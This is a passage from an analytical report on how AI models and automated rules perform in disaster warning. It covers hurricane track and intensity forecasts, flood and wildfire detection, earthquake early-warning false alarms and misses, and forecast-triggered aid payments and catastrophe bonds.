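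Other AI models did much worse on wind. ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, runs an AI model alongside its physics-based one. Local 10 reports that the AI model predicted tracks better but had essentially no skill in predicting intensity. Its training data came from ERA5, whose grid is too coarse to show the core of a hurricane, and training to minimise error made it predict that storms would weaken too quickly. DeepMind added historical records of each storm's maximum winds to its own model's training data.

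### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa formed in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025 and hit south-western Jamaica a week later with winds of 160 knots, tying the Atlantic record for wind speed at landfall. The forecasts for the storm show how people and models influenced each other from day to day.

The forecasters moved first. On 22 October the Hurricane Center predicted rapid intensification, a gain of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, three to four days before it would happen. Lowry, in *Melissa Forecast to Rapidly Strengthen into a Major Hurricane this Weekend*, reported that the centre had never explicitly done this so far ahead, and that its forecast was more aggressive than most models, DeepMind's included. (Michael Lowry, a former adviser to the centre, also wrote the Local 10 articles.)

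By the next afternoon Melissa was still a lopsided storm with 40-knot winds, and its structure made much strengthening unlikely in the short term. But all 50 members of DeepMind's ensemble predicted that it would become a major hurricane (Category 3 or above). In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), Philippe Papin also forecast a major hurricane, with peak winds of 125 knots (Category 4).

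Papin was more cautious about the track. DeepMind's average track had jumped since that morning from the north-eastern side of the range of models to the south-western side. He moved the official track only slightly, blending DeepMind's forecast with the "corrected consensus", which combines several models and adjusts for their past biases.

On 25 October, about 40 of the 50 ensemble members had the storm reaching Category 5, as in earlier runs. Papin wrote in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) that he was not ready to forecast a Category 5 storm while the track was so uncertain. He forecast a peak of 135 knots, 2 knots below the Category 5 threshold. He also discounted the GFS, which had forecast Melissa's track too far east since the storm formed. He was right to do so, as the GFS's average five-day track error for Melissa was 500 miles,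 according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025).

Papin's hesitation over Category 5 did little harm. Reinhart, one of the centre's senior specialists, reports in the presentation *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that Jamaica had nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, so the official forecast must have changed within hours. Over the whole storm, the official wind forecasts for up to four days ahead had smaller errors than those of every model. DeepMind's track forecasts were comparable to the official ones or slightly better, and much more accurate than those of the other individual models.

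Google DeepMind says that its model gave 80% confidence in a Category 5 landfall five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead. Papin's count of 40 in 50 members, or 80%, came almost exactly three days before landfall. The two may have counted different things, since a member can reach Category 5 at sea and weaken before landfall, or later runs that day may have given a higher probability. It is hard to check whether such figures are calibrated, because very few storms have gone from 40 knots to Category 5.

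ECMWF's models did worse. *Hurricane Melissa*, the centre's own review by Magnusson and Prates, found that its AI ensemble missed the intensification entirely. Some members of the physics-based ensemble predicted it, but none made the storm as strong as it became. Both ensembles also had Melissa turning north too early. When the storm was at its strongest, ECMWF's estimate of its *current* central pressure was wrong by around 60 hPa, even though aircraft were measuring the pressure directly. Most AI weather models start from an estimate of this kind, so a forecaster who reads the aircraft reports may have important information that the model lacks.

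### What Jamaica did with the forecast

The Hurricane Center had no authority to order evacuations in Jamaica. In its discussion of 23 October, it advised people there to finish their preparations quickly. The prime minister declared the whole island a threatened area on 24 October and announced a mandatory evacuation on 26 October, about two days before landfall. ODPEM's *Mandatory Evacuation Order Issued for Several South Coast Communities* (2025), from the national disaster agency, lists seven communities, all in or near Kingston or along the coast of two neighbouring parishes.

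None of them was in St Elizabeth, the south-western parish that officials later expected to be hit hardest. The Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that on the morning of landfall, more than 6,000 people were in shelters across the island but only 289 in St Elizabeth. Residents there were phoning to ask for transport. The minister in charge told officials to do whatever they could, but the regular evacuation service had already stopped because the hurricane was too close.

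The forecast may be part of the reason. Four days before landfall, the official track passed within 11 nautical miles of where Melissa came ashore. By the next day, it showed landfall well to the east. A planner who focused on the newer track would have looked at the wrong stretch of coast. The Hurricane Center publishes a cone around its track because the track can be wrong, but it sizes each circle in the cone so that the storm's centre should stay inside only two-thirds of the time.

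Reinhart gives preliminary death tolls of 45 in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti. Evan Thompson, who heads Jamaica's weather service, told Google DeepMind that early evacuation and better preparation save lives. That is very plausible, but nobody can tell from these tolls how many people the extra notice saved, or how many more a different evacuation order would have saved.

### The 2026 season

DeepMind's lead in forecasting storm tracks grew in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, published preliminary figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, for storms up to 6 September. The model's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and the corrected consensus did best. In August, ECMWF introduced a correction for its AI model's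 tendency to underestimate storm intensity. The correction cut the intensity error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms, but it applies only to the single forecast, not yet to the ensemble.

Hurricane Isaias hit Florida near Destin in October as a Category 2 storm. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported that conventional models at first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, relayed an evaluation by HurriLab, a weather company, that ranked DeepMind's ensemble first, the European and American AI ensembles next and the physics-based ones a distant third. The physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day late, while DeepMind's predicted the time to within a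 few hours three days ahead. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, had defended the official forecast in the Weather Service's interview before leaving the centre.

Forecasters seem to have lost some accuracy on Isaias by adjusting the official track too cautiously. They moved it east on 7 October, two days before landfall, but EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that it still lay west of both DeepMind's average and the corrected consensus. The Hurricane Center's full verification of the storm will be better evidence than one news item.

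Some of this caution is deliberate. Lowry explains that forecasters adjust gradually because a model's shift may reverse six hours later, and that the centre accepts some loss of accuracy for consistency. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were much smaller than the official ones, but its early forecasts shifted far more from one to the next. Average error doesn't measure the harm such shifts can do. If a county ordered an evacuation at noon, cancelled it at six and ordered it again at midnight, it would soon have trouble getting residents to leave.

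### River and flash floods

The best-known figures on AI river forecasts come from a developer, Google. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (Nevo et al., 2022) describes the system that the company ran in India and Bangladesh during the 2021 monsoon. The system checks incoming gauge readings, forecasts the river's level, maps the land that the water will cover and distributes alerts. It sent more than 100 million alerts to residents and authorities that season. That figure measures reach, but not how many alerts were false or how many people moved because of one.

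Google later extended its forecasts to rivers without gauges. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) found that an AI model's forecasts up to five days ahead were at least as reliable as same-day estimates from a leading European global system. The developer ran this test itself, using past records. The main result on severity was for floods that occur about once in five years. A few decades of data will contain several floods of that size, but may contain none as rare as the 2021 flood on the Ahr.

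Flash floods are harder to forecast, and the forecasts are harder to score. In the United States, forecasters compare radar estimates of rainfall with the amount that would make small streams overflow, and issue a warning for a specific area. They count the warning as correct if someone reports flooding there. A flood at night in a thinly populated valley may go unreported, so some of the recorded "false alarms" were probably real floods. An AI model trained on those reports would underestimate the flood risk in such valleys.

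### Wildfire detection

California's state fire agency, Cal Fire, began using AI in 2023 to look for smoke in images from ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than 1,000 cameras run by the University of California San Diego. When the software flags something, staff at a command centre check the image and decide whether to send a crew. In the first two months, the software found 77 fires before anyone called 911, *Time* magazine reported that year.

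This count of successes comes from the system's operators, without matching counts of false alarms or of fires that callers reported first. False alarms matter a great deal at this scale. If software checked 1,000 cameras once a minute, it would examine 1.44 million images a day, and an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 14 false alarms daily.

Human review suits this task unusually well, though. Looking at a picture takes seconds, a short delay even when a fire is spreading, and 14 pictures a day is a light load. The reviewer can also turn a second camera towards the smoke. Reviewers would find it harder to keep up on a day of high wind and dust, when there would be more false alarms and more real fires.

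Satellites cover places without cameras. The American weather satellites that stay above one point on the equator scan the country every five minutes, but their heat-detecting pixels are about 2 km wide. Satellites in lower orbits can pick out smaller fires but pass over only a few times a day. Both kinds detect heat from any source, so somebody still has to tell a wildfire from a planned burn or a gas flare.

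### Detecting and forecasting COVID-19

In February 2020, O'Brien and Larson of the Associated Press reconstructed the timing of early COVID-19 alerts. HealthMap, a Boston program that scans online news and social media for signs of disease, issued an alert late on 30 December 2019, but rated its seriousness at only three out of five. Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist in New York, had begun work on an alert about four hours earlier. Hers went out half an hour after HealthMap's and was much more informative. Many news reports early in 2020 credited AI with spotting the disease before people did.

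The software was therefore 30 minutes faster, and it relied on what people in Wuhan had already written. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency a month later, on 30 January. Faster detection could have shortened that delay only if somebody had been prepared to act on an ambiguous alert.

Forecasts of the epidemic's course are much better documented, because American researchers collected them in a common format before the outcomes were known. Lopez and colleagues, in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams, who used statistical and epidemiological models as well as machine learning. Combining the teams' forecasts worked better than using individual models, and most forecasts beat a simple baseline overall. But the forecasts did worst when cases were changing quickly. As the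 winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the ranges meant to contain the actual number 95% of the time did so less than half the time. A hospital manager deciding whether to open another ward would have needed the forecasts most in those weeks.

Public health agencies have since changed their methods. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention opened a forecasting centre in 2022, and its joint forecasting projects switched from predicting reported cases, which depend on how many people get tested, to predicting hospital admissions. During the pandemic, the agency also expanded its testing of sewage for viruses, which can reveal a rise in infections among people who never see a doctor. Better data help forecasters predict the next wave of a known disease, but for a new disease they will again have few past waves to learn from.

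### Measuring what people add

The hurricane record comes closest to showing whether human judgement helps. Forecasters see a version of DeepMind's forecast before they issue their own, so the difference in error between the two forecasts measures the net effect of departing from the model. By that measure, copying the model in 2025 would have made forecasters more accurate on Atlantic storm tracks one to three days ahead, but less accurate on eastern Pacific wind speeds at every lead time. A forecasting office could reasonably give the model more weight on tracks and keep its own judgement on wind speeds.

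There is much less evidence on forecasts of the most dangerous storms. The 2025 comparison included only 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic, many issued six hours apart for the same storm and so likely to share errors. Three storms reached Category 5, and only one, Melissa, struck land at that strength. Melissa is good evidence that a model can predict such a storm, but one success can't establish how often the model would miss one.

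For decisions that follow a forecast or detection, the usual problem is that nobody recorded what people would have done without the AI. A fire agency's log may show when a crew left, but not whether the dispatcher would have sent it without the alert. The Hurricane Center's discussions are a useful model. Three days before the outcome was known, Papin wrote down what DeepMind's ensemble showed, how far he was willing to follow it, and why. If emergency managers kept similar notes when they ordered an evacuation or decided to wait, they could learn which of their departures from the software's advice were worth making.

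## Performance in use: alerts and payments issued automatically

Earthquake warning systems send alerts without human approval because there are only seconds to act, whereas a hurricane forecaster has hours to weigh a model's output. Some aid programmes and insurance contracts also pay out automatically when a forecast or measurement crosses a pre-agreed trigger, although there are usually days in which somebody could decide. Their designers want to prevent hesitation, since officials find it hard to justify spending money on a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

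### From the first tremor to the alert

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. P waves travel at about 7 km a second and do little damage. S waves bring the stronger shaking but travel at only about 4 km a second. A warning system tries to detect the P waves and send an alert before the S waves arrive.

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) runs the best-documented national system, which works in four steps:

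1. Seismometers near the source detect the first P waves and send their readings to the agency. It draws on about 690 instruments of its own and a research institute's network of about 970, some of them on the sea floor.
2. Software estimates where the earthquake began and its magnitude, a measure of its overall size.
3. From these it predicts the shaking in each district. Japan measures local shaking on an intensity scale from 0 to 7, with levels 5 and 6 each split into lower and upper.
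4. If the prediction reaches lower 5 anywhere, the system issues a public warning. Phones, broadcasters and town loudspeakers pass it on.

JMA also issues forecasts of weaker shaking, which businesses and some phone apps use.

The S waves keep moving during the several seconds these steps take. Suppose the nearest seismometer is 28 km from the source. P waves reach it after 4 seconds, and the software issues a warning 5 seconds later. By then the S waves have travelled 36 km, and anyone closer than that gets no warning. A town 100 km away gets 16 seconds, but it would lose all of them if a duty officer took that long to approve the warning.

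Sixteen seconds of warning gives people time to get under a table and lets a high-speed train slow down before the shaking arrives. A train travelling at 285 km/h and losing 3.6 km/h each second would need about 80 seconds to stop. After 16 seconds it would have slowed to about 227 km/h, with 37% less energy to dissipate if it derailed. A false alarm does little harm by comparison, since people shelter for a minute and trains run late, so the cost-loss rule justifies acting on weak evidence.

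### What a few more seconds would buy

A magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck off Sanriku, on Japan's north-east coast, on 20 April 2026. JMA's first logged estimate, 5.3 seconds after the first detection, was magnitude 4.7. The estimate rose to 5.4 half a second later, 6.0 after 9 seconds and 6.2 after 11 seconds. A magnitude 7.7 earthquake releases nearly 180 times as much energy as a magnitude 6.2. A large fault takes tens of seconds to finish breaking, so the earliest data may not show how big the earthquake will become.

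Early estimates can also be far too high. In August 2026, the Institute of Care-Life, a private laboratory in Chengdu, sent an alert five seconds after an earthquake struck Yibin, in south-west China. The alert gave a magnitude of 7.7, but China's official network put it at 4.7. According to Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026), the laboratory's estimate fell to 6.4 a second later and to 3.7 a second after that.

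Waiting two more seconds would have prevented that false alarm. In a real earthquake, the S waves would have travelled another 8 km in that time, and people in a ring 8 km wide would have lost their warning. Designers have to choose the delay before they know whether it will prevent a false alarm or cost people a warning in the next earthquake.

### Japan's record

JMA issued 298 public warnings and 17,485 forecasts between October 2007 and March 2024, according to the agency's 2024 review. It issued another 13 warnings and 923 forecasts in 2025, according to its figures for that year. The first seven warnings in 2025 came between 4.8 and 22.3 seconds after detection. The four slowest of these were for earthquakes near the Tokara Islands, a remote chain in the south-west with little land for seismometers.

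Shaking reached lower 5 in four of those seven earthquakes. In the other three it peaked at 4, one level below the threshold for a warning. The system also failed to warn of at least two earthquakes that reached lower 5 that year, both near the Tokara Islands. JMA's June and September reports show that it predicted a 4 on 30 June and issued no intensity prediction on 17 September.

The agency scores accuracy using earthquakes with an observed or predicted intensity of at least 4. It counts a district's prediction as correct if it was within one level of the strongest shaking there. Noguchi, a JMA official, gives a score of 78.8% for 2024. The test is generous, because a prediction of lower 5 counts as correct even if the district gets a 4. That is probably reasonable for someone deciding whether to shelter, but the same event would be a false alarm for a factory that shuts down at lower 5.

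#### Earthquakes that arrive together

The system performed worst after the magnitude 9 earthquake of 11 March 2011. JMA's monthly counts show 5 warnings in all of 2010 and 97 in 2011, 45 of them in March. Many were for real and dangerous aftershocks. But aftershocks often struck different places at nearly the same time, and the agency acknowledged in its 2022 review that the software frequently treated them as one earthquake and predicted too much shaking.

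A formula that Japanese seismologists have long used for magnitude helps to explain the error:

*M* = log₁₀ *A* + 1.73 log₁₀ *D* − 0.83,

where *A* is the ground's movement in micrometres and *D* is the distance from the source in kilometres. (The warning software uses other formulas, but they also have to correct for distance.) Suppose two small earthquakes occur 300 km apart within a few seconds. A station 30 km from one of them records strong motion. If the software assumes that the waves came from the other earthquake, it sets *D* to 300 instead of 30, which raises the estimated magnitude by 1.73. Two tremors that would barely rattle windows can then look like one destructive earthquake.

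The aftershocks also exposed a programming fault. Early on 12 March 2011, the system sent 81 forecasts in about two minutes. In a notice that day, JMA explained that the software had sent the same forecast repeatedly because of a very rare combination of conditions that arose when it handled several earthquakes at once.

JMA later changed the method in two ways. Aftershocks in Kumamoto caused the same confusion in April 2016, and that December JMA introduced software that tests many possible sources against the data from all stations together, including those that have not yet recorded any shaking. This makes it easier to tell whether two signals belong to one earthquake. In March 2018 it added a method that predicts similar shaking around any seismometer that measures strong shaking, without estimating the earthquake's source. This avoids errors in location and magnitude but gives less warning,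 because it can predict shaking only a short distance ahead of the waves. JMA combines the results of both methods.

#### Errors with new causes

The redesign dealt with overlapping aftershocks, but serious overestimates continued for other reasons. JMA explained earlier overestimates in notices from 2009, 2013 and 2020, and Noguchi described the 2024 case.

| Date | Actual magnitude | Software's estimate | Cause |
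|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | Small | Far too high | A contractor's update made one station exaggerate its readings |
| August 2013 | 2.3 | Far too high | Wrong time stamps turned a sea-floor seismometer's data into noise |
| July 2020 | 5.8 | 7.3 | A wrong location, combined with data from a station over 800 km from it |
| June 2024 | 6.0 | 7.4 | A wrong location made the software measure S waves as if they were P waves |

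The warning in July 2020 covered 15 prefectures, including Tokyo, but no instrument recorded an intensity of 1 or higher. JMA responded by excluding stations more than 700 km from the estimated source when calculating magnitude.

Safeguards can also slow a system down. To prevent another false alarm, in 2013 the agency stopped using all five seismometers on the affected sea-floor cable until it could correct the software. It warned that alerts for earthquakes near those seismometers might come 2 to 12 seconds later. A delay in that range could have left a town that normally gets 10 seconds of warning with none.

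At 12:40 p.m. on 16 October 2026, the system warned people from Hokkaido to central Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, larger than any ever recorded. The actual earthquake was magnitude 6.9 and deep beneath Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) reports that the system predicted shaking of 7, the top of the scale, but the strongest actual shaking was 1. The warning sounded on millions of phones, according to CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026). It also set off the earthquake protection system on the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka. The television network FNN (2026) reported that trains between Shin-Yokohama and Toyohashi stopped until about 1 p.m.

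The rule from 2020 should have helped to prevent this. Akinai (2026) reported in a Japanese online newspaper two days later that the rule had not been working. News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* gives the agency's findings from November. A mistake during a system update had let data from distant stations back into the calculation. A separate programming defect allowed the software to use one location for the earthquake's magnitude and another for the expected shaking. JMA has corrected both.

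The software had made another mistake that June, when it interpreted waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Philippines as a local earthquake of magnitude 5.4 in Miyagi. The predicted shaking intensity was 4, too low for a public warning, so the mistake caused much less trouble than October's. In a notice of 8 June, JMA said it was studying better ways to identify distant earthquakes.

### ShakeAlert and the earthquake that never happened

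The US Geological Survey runs a similar system, ShakeAlert, for California, Oregon and Washington. Since 2019 it has issued more than 170 accurate alerts. It has sometimes alerted too wide an area, but on 4 December 2025 it reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, when there was none. Robert de Groot, who leads the operations team, told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that this was its first completely false alert.

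ShakeAlert issued a false alert after five seismometers appeared to agree, according to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data centres, a fourth was broken, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

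Requiring several stations to agree protects well against independent faults. Suppose, for illustration, that each station has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false reading at a given moment. Five stations would then all give false readings by chance once in 10¹⁵ such moments. If three of them share a link, a single fault in it can cause false readings from all three. If that fault also has a one-in-1,000 chance, the probability of five false readings rises to one in 10⁹, a million times higher. Designers of any warning system that counts agreeing sensors therefore need to check what the sensors share.

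The alert reached people nearly 200 miles away, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some emergency call centres became busy, and Carson City began to prepare for damage. In a letter released by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office (2025), members of Congress asked the Survey which criteria determine whether an alert goes out.

One criterion for issuing alerts is the threshold for shaking, which ShakeAlert's partners can set low. When a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck Mendocino County in June 2026, people in Oakland and Berkeley received alerts but felt very little. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) attributes the alerts to a minimum threshold of "weak" shaking. The low threshold is well justified because early estimates can fall as far short as they did for the Sanriku earthquake, so a system that alerted people only when it predicted strong shaking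 would often alert them too late.

It is less clear how much such alerts reduce trust. *Enrique Arango Warns After False Earthquake Alert* (Marquez, 2026) reported that, after a false alert in Cuba, the head of the country's seismological service warned that nobody would believe a real one. Google's users seem more forgiving. In the company's survey, 79% of people who received an alert but felt no shaking still rated it very helpful. However, people who had already turned off the alerts couldn't answer, and an alert for a distant earthquake is easier to forgive than one for an earthquake that never happened.

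### Phones as seismometers

Many earthquake-prone countries have no dense network of seismometers. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes how Google uses Android phones instead. Every phone contains an accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen when the owner tilts the phone. If a stationary phone detects what might be a P wave, it sends a signal and its approximate location to a server. The server looks for a pattern in the signals from many phones, estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, and sends one of two alerts. "BeAware" warns of light shaking. "TakeAction", for stronger shaking, takes over the screen and plays a loud sound.

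By mid-2025 Google's system had detected over 18,000 earthquakes and sent 790 million alerts for more than 2,000 of them. With it, the number of people worldwide with access to earthquake warnings had grown from about 250 million to 2.5 billion. According to *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (Boone and Rodriguez, 2026), Google's alerts are the only ones available in Venezuela, where two deadly earthquakes struck in June 2026. A private company therefore has the decision authority there that a government agency has in Japan.

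Google's earthquake warning system has issued few false alerts. Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system* reports three among 1,279 alerts up to March 2024. Thunderstorms caused two. The third came from a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once, another case of sensors sharing a cause of error.

Timing is a greater limitation. Among users who gave feedback, 36% had received the alert before the shaking began, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. In the magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025, the longest warnings went to people far from the source, who needed them least. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system detected the earthquake in 5.31 seconds and alerted over 16 million users. People who went on to feel weak shaking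 had a median of 56 seconds' warning. Stogaitis's earlier account gives a range from a few seconds to 20 seconds for those who felt moderate to strong shaking.

#### The 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye

Semafor's *Google harnesses Android to track earthquakes* (2025) reports that the system underestimated the two major earthquakes that struck Türkiye on 6 February 2023. According to figures the BBC published in July 2025, the system estimated the magnitude of the first at between 4.5 and 4.9, when it was actually 7.8. Google sent only 469 TakeAction alerts, although about 10 million people were close enough to need one. About half a million people received the quieter BeAware alert. The earthquake struck at 4:17 a.m., when most people were asleep and only the louder TakeAction alert was likely to wake them. The earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people in Türkiye and Syria.

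A simple count of alerts would record this event as a success, because the system detected a real earthquake and sent an alert. The failure was in the choice between two actions. Records of automatic systems should therefore show whether people received the right instruction, not only whether they received one.

Google's researchers later revised the software and ran it on data from the same earthquake, and it produced 10 million TakeAction alerts. They already knew what had gone wrong, so this result doesn't show how the system would handle the next magnitude 7.8 earthquake. The general record is more encouraging, with the median error in the first magnitude estimate falling from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. But that figure comes mostly from moderate earthquakes, which are far more common, so it is weak evidence of the system's accuracy in very large ones.

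### How agencies set a trigger when there is time

A river flood may give several days' notice. With a pre-agreed trigger, an aid agency decides in advance which forecast will release the money, how much it will send and to whom. If it instead met to decide after a bad forecast arrived, it might ask for another forecast before sending anything.

To choose the threshold, analysts can run the forecasting model on past years and compare the results with the floods that followed. Suppose an agency has 40 years of such forecasts, in which eight years had severe floods. It might find the following:

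| Pay if the forecast chance of a severe flood exceeds | Years with payments | Floods caught | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 50% | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 70% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

At $1 million a payment, the lowest threshold would cost an average of $350,000 a year and the highest $125,000. The best threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does. A false alarm does less harm when it triggers a cash payment than when it triggers an evacuation, because a poor family can still use the money if no flood comes. But the payment may leave the agency with no money for a real flood later in the season, so a small fund needs a higher threshold than a large one.

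The record is also too short to make the choice precise. With six of eight floods caught, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 35% to 97%. For floods that occur on average once in 20 years, 40 years of data would contain about two.

In 2020, United Nations agencies used a two-stage trigger for floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. Preparations, such as checking lists of recipients, started when a forecast more than a week ahead gave at least a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood. A shorter-range forecast of water well above the official danger level then triggered the release of the money. Splitting the decision let the agencies do the slow, cheap work on weaker evidence and release the money only on stronger evidence. Both forecasts crossed their thresholds that July.

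### Does early cash help?

In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, Pople, Hill, Dercon and Brunckhorst (2021) evaluated the Bangladesh payments, in which the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households. They compared recipients with similar households that had not been paid for administrative reasons. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less on costly terms.

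These are useful effects for a single small payment, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Households were not randomly assigned to receive the payment, so those that missed out may have differed in other ways, such as by being harder to reach. Those households also received no early cash, so the main result mostly measures the value of having money in a flood. To find out what the forecast added, researchers would have to compare these payments with equal ones sent after the water had risen.

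Gros and colleagues (2019) also found benefits in an earlier, smaller study of payments of about $60 that the Red Cross sent to roughly 1,000 households before floods in Bangladesh in 2017. Compared with similar households nearby, recipients had better access to food, took on less high-interest debt and reported less distress.

#### GiveDirectly in Nigeria

In 2024, GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, tried a less automatic approach in Kogi State, on the Niger River. Its staff decided when to pay, using local knowledge and forecasts, including those from Google's AI-based Flood Hub. Residents helped identify how floods usually develop and monitored the water themselves. This is the charity's own account, as relayed in Ya Libnan's *When AI gives families time to escape a flood* (2026).

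The charity paid 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October, before the flood peaked on 21 October. Each recipient got $105 in the first payment. Families used the money to move children and elderly relatives to safer places, stock up on essentials, and make rafts or platforms to keep their food and possessions above the water. Identity checks delayed some payments, and people without phones were harder to reach.

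The dates suggest that the payments relied heavily on local knowledge. They came between 15 and 53 days before the peak. Matias and Brandt (2026) report in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* that Google's river forecasts reach up to seven days ahead. A Flood Hub forecast of the peak therefore can't have prompted any of the payments, although forecasts of earlier high water may have. People who live beside the Niger know that it rises over many weeks and which fields it reaches first.

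The programme had no comparison group, so it can't show how much loss the payments prevented. It does show a way to correct a model for conditions missing from its data. Human review adds most when people have evidence independent of the forecast, such as a resident seeing water in a side channel. But this arrangement protects less against hesitation than a fixed trigger does, because somebody still has to weigh the two kinds of evidence and commit the money.

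### Jamaica's catastrophe bond

Governments also use triggers to insure themselves. In 2024 the World Bank arranged a $150 million catastrophe bond for Jamaica. Investors put up the money and earn interest on it. If a sufficiently severe hurricane hits during the bond's term, some or all of the money goes to Jamaica. Investors get back whatever is left when the term ends.

The contract defines severity by the storm's central air pressure as it crosses set zones around the island. Lower pressure generally means stronger winds. Damage can take months to assess, and a government and its investors might dispute it, but the US National Hurricane Center reports the central pressure of every storm, so an independent agent can calculate the payment within weeks.

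Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024 as a Category 4 storm. It tore off roofs, cut power to much of the island and ruined crops, especially in the southern parish of St Elizabeth. But the bond paid nothing, because the storm's central pressure was not low enough in the zones used to determine a payout. Hurricane Melissa came ashore in October 2025 with far lower pressure, and Jamaica received the full $150 million. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated the physical damage at $8.8 billion, so the bond covered less than 2% of it.

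| | Hurricane Beryl, 2024 | Hurricane Melissa, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Passed south of the island | Struck the south-west coast |
| Pressure trigger | Not reached | Passed by a wide margin |
| Payment | $0 | $150 million |

Insurers use the term "basis risk" for this gap between the measured quantity and the actual loss. A family in St Elizabeth that lost its roof in Hurricane Beryl had the same loss regardless of the air pressure over the sea. The problem would be worse with a weak storm that stalled over the mountains and caused landslides for three days, because its pressure might never come near the threshold.

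The bond worked as designed. A trigger that is easier to meet makes cover more expensive. If the trigger has a 2% chance of paying the full amount each year, investors expect to lose $3 million a year and will charge more than that. At 5%, the expected loss is $7.5 million. Jamaica kept the bond for extreme storms and relied on other sources of money for lesser ones, including a regional insurance fund, which did pay after Beryl. Critics could still reasonably argue that the bond's designers set the wrong threshold, or that pressure is too crude a measure for an island whose losses depend so much on rain and on where a storm passes.

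### Decisions made in advance

People still make the decisions in all of these systems, but they make them in advance. They have time to consult engineers, accountants and residents, but can only plan for events they have imagined. JMA's engineers had not prepared their software for dozens of overlapping aftershocks, and it kept issuing warnings anyway. Software that follows a fixed rule applies it to whatever readings arrive, including unfamiliar ones that a person might notice are strange.

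Engineers often add a missing rule after the first failure, as JMA did with its 700 km limit. The failure in October 2026 shows that such a rule also needs maintenance. An agency can keep the recordings from every past false alarm and miss, and run them through the software after each update. A replay of the July 2020 data might have revealed that the limit no longer worked. Such tests protect only against repeats of old mistakes, but these were frequent enough in Japan to make the tests worthwhile.

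Decisions made in advance also need a review date. River channels shift, towns spread onto floodplains, and a $53 payment buys less each year. Without review, a trigger gradually comes to reflect conditions that no longer exist.

### Overrides and how often people use them

People can intervene in earthquake warning mainly by cancelling alerts. JMA had issued more than 300 public warnings before October 2026, and the technology site TECH+ (2026) reports that it had never cancelled one until the false magnitude 9.9 warning. That cancellation came after eight minutes, much too late to stop anyone from taking cover. People could still learn from it that they were safe, and it could help railways resume service. The Shinkansen restarted about 12 minutes later.

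A cancellation also has to reach everyone who received the alert. Rappler, a Philippine news site, describes an earlier false report of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake near Tokyo. JMA withdrew the report immediately, but some app operators didn't get the withdrawal in time, and users of one app received a warning of a huge earthquake. Accounts differ on how long it took to cancel ShakeAlert's false alert in Nevada. *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* (Fang, 2025) reports a cancellation after several minutes, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* says it took roughly an hour. FOX Weather also says that the event disappeared from the Survey's information within moments, so the two figures may refer to different steps.

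A seismologist can cancel a false earthquake alert but usually can't correct a missed one in time. By the time they notice that the software has underestimated an earthquake, the S waves have usually reached the people who needed the warning. In a flood, by contrast, an official can order an evacuation even if the software didn't recommend one.

People also stand in for automatic equipment when it breaks. In February 2026, Japan tested the system that starts municipal loudspeakers without local approval. Eight of the 1,727 participating municipalities failed to reach residents, according to Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2026). The agency told municipalities with broken equipment to keep staff on duty around the clock until it was repaired, so that someone could pass on warnings manually.

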